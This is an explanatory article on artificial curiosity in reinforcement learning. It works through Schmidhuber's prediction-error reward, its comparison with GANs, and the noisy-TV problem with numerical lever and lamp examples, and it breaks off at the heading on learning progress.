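# Artificial curiosity: rewarding machines for prediction error and learning progress

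## Controllers, world models and the need to explore

Artificial curiosity is a family of machine learning methods that reward a program for what it learns about its surroundings, whether or not the learning helps with an assigned task. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber published the first versions in 1990 and 1991. In them, one part of the program learns to predict what will happen next, and another part, which chooses the actions, earns reward when those predictions fail or when they improve. Much of the later research grew out of the choice between rewarding failure and rewarding improvement. Researchers have since built the idea into robots, programs that play video games and, most recently, language models.

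### Learning from reward in a small maze

The methods rest on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. Researchers call the program, or the robot it drives, the agent. Around 1990 Richard Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, used the example of a maze of 6 by 9 squares, some of them blocked, with one start square and one goal square. The square the agent occupies is the state. Its actions are up, down, left and right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. The reward is 0 for every move except the one that enters the goal, which earns +1 and returns the agent to the start. The agent begins with no information about the maze or the rewards.

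Its objective is to make the discounted sum of its future rewards as large as possible:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, so a reward counts for less the later it comes. If γ = 0.9 and we count a single trip, the best achievable sum is 1 from a square beside the goal, 0.9 from two moves away, and 0.9 to the thirteenth power, about 0.25, from fourteen moves away. Shorter routes therefore score higher, even without an explicit instruction to hurry. The controller is the part of the agent that chooses actions and learns from reward. It learns a rule that maps states to actions, which later papers call a policy.

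Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in his 1989 Cambridge thesis, is one way for a controller to learn. It keeps a table with a number Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. The number is a running estimate of the discounted sum that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can from then on. After each move the controller adjusts one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

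Here s′ is the state the agent has just reached, the maximum is over the actions b available there, and α is a learning rate. The bracketed term is the difference between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one, and the update reduces that difference by a fraction α.

If every entry starts at 0, α = 0.5 and each trip ends at the goal, the first trip changes only the entry for the last move, which rises to 0.5. The next time the agent takes the same route, the second-to-last move leads to a square with a positive value, so its entry rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. The last move's entry rises to 0.75. Value spreads backwards from the goal at about one square per trip.

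### When the reward almost never comes

The procedure needs a first success, and in Sutton's maze one comes soon enough because the agent can undo a wrong turn. But in many problems, as Andrew Barto notes in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (2012), a non-zero reward is rare and arrives, for example, only at the end of a long sequence of actions. This condition is usually called sparse reward.

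The standard way to make a Q-learner explore is to have it act at random some of the time. Suppose a lock has four buttons, opens only after ten correct presses in a row, and resets at the first mistake. Ten random presses have one chance in 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, of opening it. If the lock required twenty presses, the odds would be about one in a trillion. The controller learns nothing from failed attempts, because every reward and every table entry is 0, so the bracket in the update is also 0 and the table doesn't change. Occasional random actions help an agent with a fair policy check the alternatives, but they are a poor way for an agent starting from nothing to find a distant reward.

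A designer could add rewards for intermediate steps, but someone must already know which steps lead to the goal. These rewards can also teach the wrong behavior. For example, a chess program that earns points for capturing pieces may learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game.

### What a world model is for

An agent could learn from the million failed attempts even without any reward, because each press shows how the lock responds. The agent's world model does this by learning to predict the next observation from past observations and actions.

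Sutton's maze experiments show one use for a world model. In his Dyna systems, the agent alternated between real moves and hypothetical ones, for which the model supplied the next square and the reward. The agent learned from both kinds of move by the same rule. Sutton compared 0, 10 and 100 hypothetical moves for each real one, averaging over 100 runs. With 100, the agent was generally following the shortest route by its fourth trip, because the hypothetical moves let it work out more of the route from the same real experience. Halfway through the second trip, the agent without a model had learned only the last step, while the agent with one had already worked out a policy that would extend almost back to the start by the end of that trip.

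Control engineers instead used world models to correct motor commands. In most control problems, the designer knows what the sensors should read but not which motor commands will produce those readings. If a neural network has learned how commands change readings, the engineer can trace an error in the readings back through the network to work out how to correct the command. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, credits such designs to Paul Werbos and Michael Jordan.

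Researchers disagree about how much weight prediction deserves. Barto holds that it is useful only as an aid to control. Nobody can change the weather, for example, but a forecast lets people cancel a picnic or carry an umbrella. On that view, an agent needs only local models that serve particular skills, and should be encouraged to acquire a broad range of skills. Barto contrasts this with Schmidhuber's emphasis on the world model itself, and leaves the question open. A reward for better prediction will aid control only to the extent that the agent can use what it learns to predict.

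### Two ways to waste experience

The quality of a world model depends on the experience used to train it, and around 1990 most designers gathered that experience by having the controller act at random. In a 1991 paper, Schmidhuber lists several such systems, including a well-known one that learned to back up a truck. He objects that random action wastes time on parts of the world that the model already predicts well and on parts where further improvement is unlikely.

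Suppose an agent wanders at random through a building with 100 rooms, visiting each equally often. Its model already predicts 60 of the rooms perfectly, another 30 contain nothing but rolling dice, and 10 contain something it could learn. Then 90% of its visits are useless. Once the model has mastered five of the 10 learnable rooms, this rises to 95%, so random exploration gets worse as learning goes on.

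The 1991 paper also criticizes existing systems for not estimating how reliable their predictions were. A controller that relies on its model everywhere will make mistakes wherever the world is uncertain. There are two forms of uncertainty, and they call for opposite responses. More data would remove epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world.

Suppose a reader has to guess the throw of a fair die and the number printed on an unread page, which could be anything from 1 to 6 with equal probability as far as the reader knows. If the penalty is the square of the error, the best single guess for each is 3.5, and the expected penalty is 35/12, or about 2.9. The reader therefore can't tell the two apart by the size of the initial error. After one look at the page, the error falls to 0 and stays there, but the penalty for the die still averages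 about 2.9 after ten thousand throws. Rereading the page is the first of Schmidhuber's wastes, and studying the die is the second.

Real cases mix epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Uncertainty about a loaded die is partly epistemic, because throwing it will reveal the bias, and partly aleatoric, because the next throw remains uncertain even when the bias is known. The two terms are a poor fit for a page in a strong cipher, which is not random, although a small neural network may never get better at predicting it. Schmidhuber's wording covers both the page and the die because it refers to the expected improvement of the model, which makes what is worth exploring depend on the learner as well as the world.

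### Extrinsic and intrinsic reward

An agent that avoided both kinds of waste would need some reason to go to one room and not another before any room had paid out. The simplest way to supply one is through the reward itself. Schmidhuber (2005), in *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements*, splits the signal in two and gives the plain sum as an example of how to combine the parts:

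r = r_ext + r_int

The first term is extrinsic reward, which the task or environment supplies, such as a game score, the +1 at the goal, or the negative reward ("pain") a robot receives when it bumps into a wall. The second is intrinsic reward, which the agent computes from its own learning or experience without reference to a task. The 1990–91 proposal was to compute it first from the world model's errors and later from the model's improvement. Setting r_ext to 0 throughout gives a purely self-motivated agent.

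Q-learning needs no other change, since it uses only the size of the reward and not its source. In the lock example, suppose the first press lights a lamp that the world model had not predicted, for an intrinsic reward of 0.2. The entry for that button rises from 0 to 0.1, which gives the controller a nonzero value to guide its choices long before the lock opens. But intrinsic reward can also outweigh the task. A reward of 0.2 at every step forever has a discounted sum of 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2, twice the value of opening the lock once. For the combined reward to serve the task, intrinsic reward has to fade when there is nothing left to learn, and whether it does depends on how the designer defines it.

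The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" come from psychology, where intrinsic motivation means doing something for its own sake. In experiments around 1950, Harry Harlow and colleagues found that rhesus monkeys worked for hours at mechanical puzzles without food or water as a reward. Psychologists who traced all motivation to hunger, thirst and similar needs had trouble explaining this.

Barto doubts that there is a sharp border between intrinsic and extrinsic reward. An animal's reward signals all arise inside its own nervous system, including those for food, and outside objects often trigger curiosity. He thinks the difference lies in how directly a behavior affects evolutionary success. Eating directly affects survival and reproduction, while play affects them through a longer and less certain chain of causes. Barto describes simulations by Satinder Singh and colleagues that are consistent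 with this view. They scored whole reward functions by how well the agents that learned from them did across varied environments, and the results suggested that the difference is one of degree. Engineers can draw the distinction more easily, because the task's reward is part of the problem they are given. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines extrinsic reward as a bounded function that the environment outputs.

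### Forerunners

Programs with something like an intrinsic reward existed before 1990. *AM* (Douglas Lenat, 1976) describes a program that explored elementary mathematics with no theorem to prove. AM started from 115 simple concepts about sets and about 250 rules of thumb, many of which rated how interesting a concept or a line of work was. It always took up the highest-rated task, and its sole aim was to keep those ratings high. One rule recommended looking at the extreme cases of any function whose outputs have an order. Applied to the function that counts a number's divisors, this rule picks out the primes. AM also arrived at natural numbers, multiplication and the conjecture that every number factors into primes in only one way. Its standard of interest came from Lenat and could not adapt to what the program found. Its performance fell off as it moved further from its starting concepts,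 because it had difficulty forming new rules to suit the new ones. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) judged that AM's seeming promise "was not borne out".

Sutton's exploration bonus was much simpler. In one version of Dyna, each action in each state carried a bonus of ε√n, where n is the number of time steps since the agent last tried that action there and ε is a small constant. Sutton tested it by letting agents learn a long route for 3,000 steps and then opening a shortcut. Only the agent with the bonus found the shortcut. Before the shortcut opened, that agent earned reward at a slightly lower rate, and Sutton expected that in a world that never changes the bonus would eventually do more harm than good. Because the bonus depends only on elapsed time, it grows at the same rate for a page the agent has already read and for a die it will never predict, so it sends the agent back to both.

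## Prediction error as a reward

Schmidhuber's first version of artificial curiosity rewards the controller for each observation according to how badly the agent's world model predicted it. Unlike Sutton's bonus, this reward depends on what the world model has learned. Schmidhuber proposed it in a technical report at the Technical University of Munich, *Making the World Differentiable* (1990), and in a conference paper, *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991).

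### Learning through a model

The word "differentiable" refers to the way the controller learned. Schmidhuber's controller was a neural network that learned by gradient descent, whereas a Q-learner keeps a record of the reward that followed each action. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each of the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) would alter the result, then moves every weight slightly in the better direction. The controller relied on a second network, the world model, to trace how its actions affected the sensor readings, as in the designs of Werbos and Jordan.

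*Learning Algorithms for Networks with Internal and External Feedback* (Schmidhuber, 1990) first describes this arrangement without curiosity. Both networks are recurrent, meaning that their units feed back into one another, so earlier inputs can affect later outputs. Suppose a lever flashes a lamp on every second pull and looks the same between pulls. A model without memory can do no better than guess 0.5 each time, so its squared error stays at 0.25. A recurrent network can learn the alternation and reduce the error to 0.

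Some of the controller's inputs are "pain units", whose desired activation is always 0. The controller learns to minimize a sum over all such units i and all future time steps t:

Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ(t))²

Here yᵢ(t) is the activation of a unit and cᵢ is its desired value. Each time step has four stages:

1. The controller computes an action from its inputs and its internal state.
2. The agent carries out the action, and new sensor readings arrive.
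3. The model predicts these readings, including pain, without seeing them.
4. The model's weights change to reduce its error. The controller's weights change to reduce pain, which the program traces back through the model.

Schmidhuber proposed two schedules for training the model and the controller. In the safer one, the model learns first, from random sequences of actions, and its weights then stay fixed while the controller learns. In the other, both networks learn at once, so the model is trained mainly on the situations that the controller encounters. This could save a great deal of effort in a complex world, but the controller may settle on whatever looks best according to a poor model and repeat "the same silly actions all the time". The model then doesn't improve, because it gets no data on what other actions would have done.

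An experiment in the same paper showed that training the controller and the model simultaneously could be difficult. The controller moved a simulated eye with about 40 inputs across a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, and had to finish on a particular part of an object. A run took about 30 steps, and the only feedback was the difference between the final view and the desired one. When both networks learned at once, a controller with fixed responses was inadequate. Schmidhuber added random variation to the responses and let the controller set its size, and the system could then learn suitable paths. Afterwards the model predicted well only in situations that the controller usually encountered.

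Random variation can stop a controller from repeating the same behavior, but it doesn't steer the controller toward what the model has yet to learn. Schmidhuber therefore suggested rewarding actions that increase the model's knowledge. This would require the model to "model its own ignorance".

### A unit that predicts the model's error

The curiosity system used prediction error as its measure of ignorance. Schmidhuber (2006), in *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts*, reduces the reward to the latest squared error:

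r_int(t + 1) = ‖ x̂(t + 1) − x(t + 1) ‖²

Here x is the list of new sensor readings and x̂ is the model's prediction of them. The double bars with the 2 mean that we square the difference for each reading and add the results. If the model predicts (0.2, 0.9) and the sensors read (0.6, 0.6), the reward is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. The model makes this prediction before it learns from the new readings, so how much it improves afterwards does not affect the reward.

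A controller that learns by gradient descent can't use the prediction error directly. The program can compute the error only after the action, and the error doesn't indicate how a different action would have changed it. Schmidhuber solved this by adding one output unit to the model network. The other outputs predict the next readings. When the readings arrive, the program computes the error of those predictions and uses it, or some function of it, as the target for the extra unit. The extra unit thus learns to predict the error of the other outputs.

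The program then changes the controller's weights to increase this unit's activation, tracing the effect back through the model as it does when reducing pain. The controller therefore learns sequences of actions that lead to mistaken predictions. Training the extra unit also changes the model's internal representations, because the unit belongs to the same network. In 1991 Sebastian Thrun and Knut Möller described related ideas, using the term "competence network" for a network that models the reliability of predictions.

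Since curiosity and pain go into the same sum, the controller can trade one against the other. Suppose the desired activations are 0 for pain and 1 for curiosity. An action with a predicted pain of 0.6 and a predicted error of 0.9 adds 0.6² + (1 − 0.9)² = 0.37 to the sum. A painless action with a predicted error of 0.3 adds (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49, so the painful action scores better. If the painful action's predicted pain were 0.8, it would add 0.65 and the painless action would score better.

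Barto quotes the 1991 paper on this point: "There is no need for devising a separate system". He thinks the idea needs clarification, but that it underlies every attempt to get intrinsic motivation from reinforcement learning.

Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, notes that the procedure's gradient descent can get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Another weakness is that the controller's corrections come from a model that is still changing.

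### Boredom at two levers

The reward leads the controller to seek out situations that the model predicts badly. The model learns from what happens there, its error falls, and the reward falls with it. The controller then turns to parts of the world that the model still can't predict. Schmidhuber called this boredom, and the system needs no separate component to detect it.

Suppose an agent has two levers that control a lamp. Lever A always leaves the lamp dark, as the model already predicts, so the error is always 0. Lever B always sets the lamp to a brightness of 0.8, but the model starts by predicting 0, so the first error is 0.8, or 0.64 when squared. If the model learns enough from each pull to halve its squared error, its first four predictions for lever B are 0, 0.23, 0.40 and 0.52. The rewards are the squared errors, 0.64, 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08.

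If curiosity is the only reward, an agent that knows the prediction errors in advance will always choose B, because A gives no reward. But B's rewards shrink with each pull. All its future rewards add up to 1.28, and the first four pulls give 1.20 of that. Now suppose each pull of A gives an extrinsic reward of 0.12. The agent should pull B three times and then switch to A, because a fourth pull of B would give only 0.08.

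In practice, a controller has to estimate these rewards from experience. Suppose the Q-learner from the previous section uses α = 0.5 and, for simplicity, γ = 0, so only the immediate reward counts. It has learned that A is worth 0.12, and it now picks B at random.

| Pull of lever B | Reward (squared error) | Controller's estimate for B afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
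| 3 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

The estimate for B first drops below 0.12 after the fifth pull, so the agent leaves two pulls late. With α = 0.1 it would leave too early, because its estimate after the first pull would be only 0.064. It would return to A even though the next two pulls of B are worth 0.32 and 0.16.

Schmidhuber acknowledges in the 2010 review that a good learner has to detect and predict the decline in curiosity reward, and that traditional algorithms are not guaranteed to do this optimally. The extra unit in the original system can also lag, since it must learn that the model's error has fallen. In the 1991 paper on curious model-building, Schmidhuber recommends a small learning rate for such error predictors so that they approximate the expected error, but this also makes them slower to adjust when the model's error falls.

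Boredom in this sense depends on what else is available. A third lever with a larger prediction error would draw the agent away from B sooner. The agent can also regain interest in B. Neural networks often forget one thing while training on another, and if the model forgot what B does, pulling B would earn curiosity reward again.

### Three premises

The case for rewarding prediction error rests on three premises:

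1. A large prediction error marks something that the model does not know.
2. The model can learn it if the agent visits that part of the world.
3. A better model helps with later tasks.

If all three hold, an agent that seeks out errors will eventually do better at its tasks. Lever B fits the first two. The model is wrong because it has not learned what the lever does, and it learns this when the agent pulls the lever. The die from the previous section doesn't fit, because the model's error in predicting it never falls.

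In 2005, Schmidhuber wrote that the first system had "implicitly and optimistically assumed" that the predictor would improve whenever its error was high. The assumption is optimistic because visiting a situation does not always make the predictor better at predicting it. Schmidhuber adds in the 2006 paper that the assumption can fail even in a world without randomness, because the predictor and its learning algorithm have limits.

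Suppose an agent can stand at positions −1, 0 and 1, where its sensor reads 1, 0 and 1, and its model can represent only straight lines. The line with the smallest total squared error predicts 2/3 everywhere, which leaves squared errors of 1/9, 4/9 and 1/9. The agent goes to position 0, where the error is largest. As the model learns there, its line falls towards 0, and the errors at the other two positions grow towards 1. When the agent moves to those positions, the line rises again. The agent could repeat this cycle forever, collecting reward without its model improving overall.

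The 1990 paper described rewarding an increase in knowledge, but the system that followed rewarded error. The difference is not apparent with lever B, because its squared error halves at each pull. The improvement is always half the error, so a reward for either would make B less attractive at the same rate. The two rewards behave differently when the error stays high, which is why Schmidhuber's 1991 revision rewarded improvement itself.

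In his 2005 and 2006 papers, Schmidhuber took it as given that building a world model is good, and set aside the possibility that "curiosity may kill the cat". He did not try to prove that a better model helps with later tasks, but his 2010 review gives the example of a baby, which can more easily plan how to relieve hunger or heat once it can predict the effects of its actions.

The simulated eye suggests a limit to this argument, because its controller learned the correct movements even though its model often predicted wrongly. Schmidhuber explained that the model only has to be good enough for the controller's corrections to point roughly in the right direction. This supports Barto's view that prediction matters only as an aid to control. An agent rewarded for every error would keep refining its model long after the improvements stopped helping with the task.

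This first version also has little experimental support. Schmidhuber's 2006 paper says that all the early work on curiosity showed that it could speed up the collection of external reward, but the 2010 review attributes that result only to the later versions, which did not reward raw error.

Researchers nevertheless kept returning to prediction error, the simpler reward. In 2004, Barto, Satinder Singh and Nuttapong Chentanez used it in agents that learned reusable skills. Frédéric Kaplan and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer also used it that year, before they switched to rewarding improvement in prediction. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module later used prediction error as a reward with deep networks.

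### A contest between two networks

The controller earns curiosity reward from the same quantity that the model learns to reduce. If w stands for the model's weights and θ for the controller's, the two are solving opposite halves of one problem:

min over w, max over θ, of E ‖ x̂ − x ‖²

E denotes the average over the situations the agent encounters. This is a minimax game, and it is zero-sum because one side's gain is the other's loss. The description covers only the curiosity reward, so a controller that also earns rewards from a task may pass up a chance to expose an error.

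If the model can learn the world, rewarding the controller for prediction error directs training to where the model predicts worst. Suppose the model's squared errors for two levers start at 0.64 and 0.32, and each pull halves the error for that lever only. A controller that always chooses the lever with the larger error pulls the first lever once and then alternates between the two. Both errors approach 0, which eventually leaves the controller with almost no reward to gain.

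Generative adversarial networks (GANs) also learn through a contest. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced them in 2014 to produce realistic data, such as images of faces. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into images. The other, the discriminator, judges whether an image comes from a collection of real ones or from the generator. In the interview *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs* (Bauman, 2025), Goodfellow compares the generator to an artist and the discriminator to an art critic.

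Schmidhuber (2019) argued that GANs "can be formulated as a special case" of the 1990 system. In the 2020 revision, he stated that GANs are an application of artificial curiosity. On this account, the generator is the controller and the image is its action. The environment responds with 1 if the image belongs to a given set and 0 otherwise. The discriminator is the world model, which tries to predict that response.

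In both systems, one network learns to increase the errors that the other learns to reduce. But a GAN's discriminator must also train on real images, because if it saw only generated ones, it could be right almost every time by answering 0. A curious agent's model, by contrast, learns from the results of the agent's own actions.

The two contests also have different ideal outcomes. Goodfellow's perfect generator leaves the discriminator unable to do better than chance. If real and generated images are equally common and the discriminator always answers 0.5, its squared error is 0.25. A curious agent in a learnable world ends with an error of 0, so its controller gets no more reward from prediction error. GANs count as a special case of artificial curiosity if opposed objectives define it, but less clearly so if the definition also includes the aim of learning about the world.

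Goodfellow and his coauthors do not seem to have published a direct answer to the claim about curiosity. The closest thing to one predates the claim and concerns a different method. "Generative Adversarial Nets" (2014) compared GANs with predictability minimization, which Schmidhuber developed in the early 1990s. In that method, one network encodes data as several numbers, and another tries to predict each number from the rest. The 2014 paper stated that this was not a minimax game. Schmidhuber disputes this, arguing that the encoder maximizes the same objective that the predictor minimizes.

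## The noisy-TV problem

Rewarding a controller for its model's prediction errors works well only if the model can eventually predict everything the controller finds. If part of the world is random, the error there never reaches 0, so the controller keeps earning reward for returning to it and tends to stay there. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a television that shows static.

### Two parts of one error

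Suppose a lamp lights with probability q. The outcome is 1 if it lights and 0 if it doesn't, and the model predicts a number p. The squared error is (1 − p)² in the first case and p² in the second, so the expected error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term (p − q)² is the epistemic part. It measures how far the model's prediction p is from the true probability q, and learning can bring it to 0. The term q(1 − q) is the aleatoric part. It does not contain p, so no change to the model can reduce it. It is 0 for a certain outcome and largest, at 0.25, for a fair coin.

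The intrinsic reward is the sum of the error that learning can remove and the error that it can't, so its size doesn't show how much there is left to learn. Suppose one lamp lights nine times in ten and another lights half the time, at random. A model that starts by predicting 0.5 for both has a squared error of 0.25 on each. Learning can remove an average of 0.16 from the first lamp's error and nothing from the second's. As the model learns, an agent rewarded for error will therefore leave the first lamp for the second, where it has nothing to learn.

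Suppose a third lever, C, is added to levers A and B from the previous section, and a fair coin flip decides whether its lamp lights. The model predicts 0.5, which is the best possible prediction, and every pull earns exactly 0.25. An agent that knows all the rewards pulls B twice, for 0.64 and 0.32. A third pull would give only 0.16, so the agent switches to C and keeps pulling it forever. It does this even if A gives an extrinsic reward of 0.12 each time, so it misses that reward. It also stops learning about B while its model still predicts a brightness of 0.40 for a lamp that always reaches 0.8.

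C becomes even more attractive if the model keeps adjusting its prediction. If the prediction moves toward each outcome of C by the same fraction as for B, it fluctuates around 0.5 and the average reward rises to about 0.29.

A designer could give intrinsic reward less weight. A weight of 0.4 reduces the reward for C to 0.10, and the agent settles at A. But this works only because A gives extrinsic reward at every pull. When extrinsic reward is sparse, any positive weight makes C the best lever until the agent's first success.

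A television attracts a curious machine much more strongly than a coin does because the reward adds up the errors for all the sensor readings. If a screen has 10,000 pixels, each black (0) or white (1) at random, the best prediction is 0.5 for every pixel, and each new frame gives a reward of 2,500. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) generalizes this by writing the next observation as g(s′, a) + ε, where g is a fixed rule that the model could learn and ε is noise unrelated to how the environment works. The larger ε is, the more the reward depends on noise.

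### From a warning to a name

Schmidhuber raised this problem early, in his 1991 paper on curious model-building. He wrote that in a non-deterministic world the controller would focus on whatever is "inherently unpredictable" and collect reward even though the model could not be expected to improve. He also described a related problem with parts of the world that follow rules that are hard to learn. A sensible system would try the easy parts first, but rewarding error encourages the opposite order if the hard parts produce larger errors.

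The screen example came later, in *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008), which describes two situations for an agent with a camera. In the dark, the agent soon predicts its unchanging input perfectly, while in front of a screen full of white noise it can predict nothing. The noise is rich in information by the standards of traditional information theory, but Schmidhuber called both situations boring because neither leaves anything to learn. A reward for prediction error soon disappears in the dark but stays high in front of the noise.

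Two papers from the AI laboratory OpenAI made the current name familiar. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (August 2018) referred to "a common thought experiment called the noisy-TV problem", which suggests that the name was already in use. They tested the idea in a simulated maze with a television that changed channels at random when the agent took a particular action. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (October 2018) gave white noise and a coin flip as examples of what attracts such an agent.

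### Which errors are worth rewarding

The October paper lists four sources of prediction error. The examples here use the levers and lamps.

| Source of error | Example | Would more visits help? |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data | Lever B after one pull | Yes |
| Randomness | Lever C | No |
| Missing information, or a model too weak for the rule | A lamp that flashes on every second pull, and a model without memory | Only if the model or its inputs change |
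| Failed optimization | A network stuck at a poor solution when its weights could represent a better one | Sometimes |

Burda and colleagues say that prediction error can be used to reward exploration because some of it comes from a shortage of data. They regard randomness, missing information and weak models as undesirable sources of error. Failed optimization is less clear-cut, because new data may move a network out of a poor solution. But a better training procedure would fix the problem more reliably, and sending the agent back to the same place does not improve the procedure.

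Rewarding errors caused by missing information would be worthwhile if the reward led the agent to find that information, but the size of an error doesn't indicate what is missing. The memoryless model's error is 0.25 for both the alternating lamp and lever C.

An agent can fall into the noisy-TV trap without confusing aleatoric with epistemic uncertainty, although Hou and colleagues describe the problem as that confusion. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) constructed a machine whose alarm either rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At startup, the agent must choose permanently between two modes. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display stays off. Play mode keeps the display running but leaves that question unanswered. The display shows digits that depend on the agent's button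 presses and colors that depend on a fair coin, and the agent knows this rule from the start.

One reward that Viteri and colleagues studied is surprise, which is −log₂ of the probability that the agent's forecast gave to what it then observed. The agent earns 1 bit for observing a fair coin flip. If it initially thinks the alarm is as likely to ring as not, it earns 2 bits for the first observation in either mode. After that, it earns another bit at every second step if the display is running, and nothing if the display is dark. Viteri and colleagues proved that, for every discount factor between 0 and 1, the policies that maximize this reward are exactly those that skip the inspection.

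An agent that inspected the machine could imitate the display by flipping its own coin. The agent that watches the real display therefore learns nothing that the inspecting agent doesn't know, and it misses the answer about the alarm. The proof is about the best policies, so the fault is in the reward, and a better learning algorithm would only make the agent choose the display more reliably.

### Hard cases

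Hou and colleagues distinguish state noise, such as a television that is already on, from action-triggered noise, such as one the agent switches on with a remote control. State noise can be harmless. A grainy camera that adds 0.25 to the expected error everywhere doesn't change the ranking of the agent's actions, although the controller needs more trials to discover that ranking. State noise traps the agent when some places are noisier than others.

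A remote control lets the agent control a source of noise. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), in discussing earlier experiments, points out that this also defeats the natural defense of ignoring whatever the agent's actions don't affect.

Leaves in the wind obey physical laws and aren't random in the way a coin flip is supposed to be, but an agent with a camera can't see the air currents and would struggle to calculate their effects if it could. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) uses this example to show how an agent that predicts pixels could remain curious forever about something that doesn't matter to it. Quartz's *Give AI curiosity and it will watch TV forever* gives the similar example of light shimmering off a waterfall.

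Pathak and colleagues proposed that the agent should model only what it can control and what can affect it, which usually excludes leaves. This tests whether something is relevant to the agent, not whether the agent can learn to predict it. If a fair coin decides whether a trapdoor opens under the agent, the outcome matters a great deal, but watching more flips won't improve the prediction. A clock in a sealed room is easy to learn but may never matter.

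Another agent's behavior is usually only partly learnable. Suppose a driver turns left at a junction 70% of the time. A model that predicts from this rate alone has an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, however many cars it observes. If the curious agent moves to where it can see the turn signal, and the driver always signals, the error can fall to 0, because the turns seemed random only for lack of information. If the driver's habits change after the model has learned them, the error may rise again, and this new error is worth the agent's attention.

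A pseudo-random number generator, which supplies dice rolls in a video game, is like the page in cipher because it computes each number from the last by a fixed rule. In the 2010 review, Schmidhuber gives a similar example, the decimal digits of π. A short program can compute them all, but a simple statistical learner that sees only the last few digits can do no better than always guessing 4.5, with an average squared error of 8.25. A learner that can search through programs might find the rule and reduce the error to 0.

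So whether the digits are a noisy TV depends on whether the learner can learn to predict them. A learner cannot verify that it never will, because past failures do not prove that the next attempt will fail. Schmidhuber allows for this in the 2008 paper, where the agent loses interest in data that "apparently" will remain incompressible, given its experience so far. Such an agent will sometimes give up on data it could have learned to predict.

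Endless new films pose a problem even without noise. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes a reward that would not distract an agent with random flips between a few preset images, but could trap it forever in front of a television that stepped through an infinite series of new images. Suppose each film is like a fresh lever B, with an error of 0.64 for the first scene and 0.32 for the second. An agent rewarded for error does best to change the channel after every scene, so it learns a little about each film and never finishes one.

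The model could learn every film, so this is not strictly a noisy TV. Whether the agent is wasting its time depends on what its designer wants. Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, consider an agent that flips through random images while a valuable goal lies elsewhere in the maze. They concede that this may count as curiosity, but call it unproductive for reaching the goal. If the designer wanted only a better world model, and the films showed how the world works, watching them to the end could be more useful than walking around the maze.

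### Is it an artefact of toy worlds?

It is easy to build an environment that causes the noisy-TV problem. When Burda and colleagues trained agents on prediction error alone in dozens of video games, the agents often made good progress. The researchers did not observe the problem in these games, so they added a television to a maze to create it. On this evidence, a designer working with ordinary games might reasonably treat the noisy TV as a theoretical problem.

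The lever example may explain why a game could hide the problem. The agent stays with noise only when the noise earns more reward than anything left to learn. If C's error were 0.015 instead of 0.25, the agent would pull B six times before turning to C. A large game keeps supplying new scenes with large errors, and training may stop before they run out. But a larger world only postpones the problem, because once the model has learned everything else, even a slight difference in noise determines where the agent goes.

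Savinov and colleagues encountered the problem without adding a television. They trained agents in randomly generated 3D mazes, with a standard set of actions that included firing a weapon. An agent rewarded for prediction error by the Intrinsic Curiosity Module learned to fire until it ran out of ammunition. In a maze with no task reward, it scored 72 on a measure of the area covered, while the same learning algorithm without a curiosity reward scored 191. The researchers were promoting a rival method, but they say they did not look for actions that would make the older one fail.

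Removing the weapon made little difference, with scores of 87 and 217. After watching videos, the researchers suspected that the agent was getting stuck near walls with varied textures, where a small movement changes the view most. If they are right, the prediction errors came from the limits of the agent's model, since wall textures are not random and no noise had been added to the environment.

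People can be distracted in a similar way. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) analyzed how 57 people moved through a network of 61 pictures by choosing among three disks on a screen. Three pictures were goals worth 2, 3 or 4 Swiss francs, and participants had to reach a goal five times. At one picture on the route, a disk led into a region of 50 other pictures, where two of the three disks led to another picture at random and the third led back out.

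Participants whose first goal was worth 2 francs had reason to look for a better one. But they kept exploring the random region, and their searches grew no shorter from the second round to the fifth. Some participants who had already found the 4-franc goal also returned to the region, although they could not earn more by doing so. Most participants could reconstruct much of the route afterwards, so poor knowledge of the layout does not easily explain the detours. Modirshanechi and colleagues explained the behavior with a model in which people seek novelty, meaning states they have seldom visited. The experiment therefore shows that randomness can distract people as well as machines, but it does not show that people reward themselves for prediction error.

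## Learning progress as a reward

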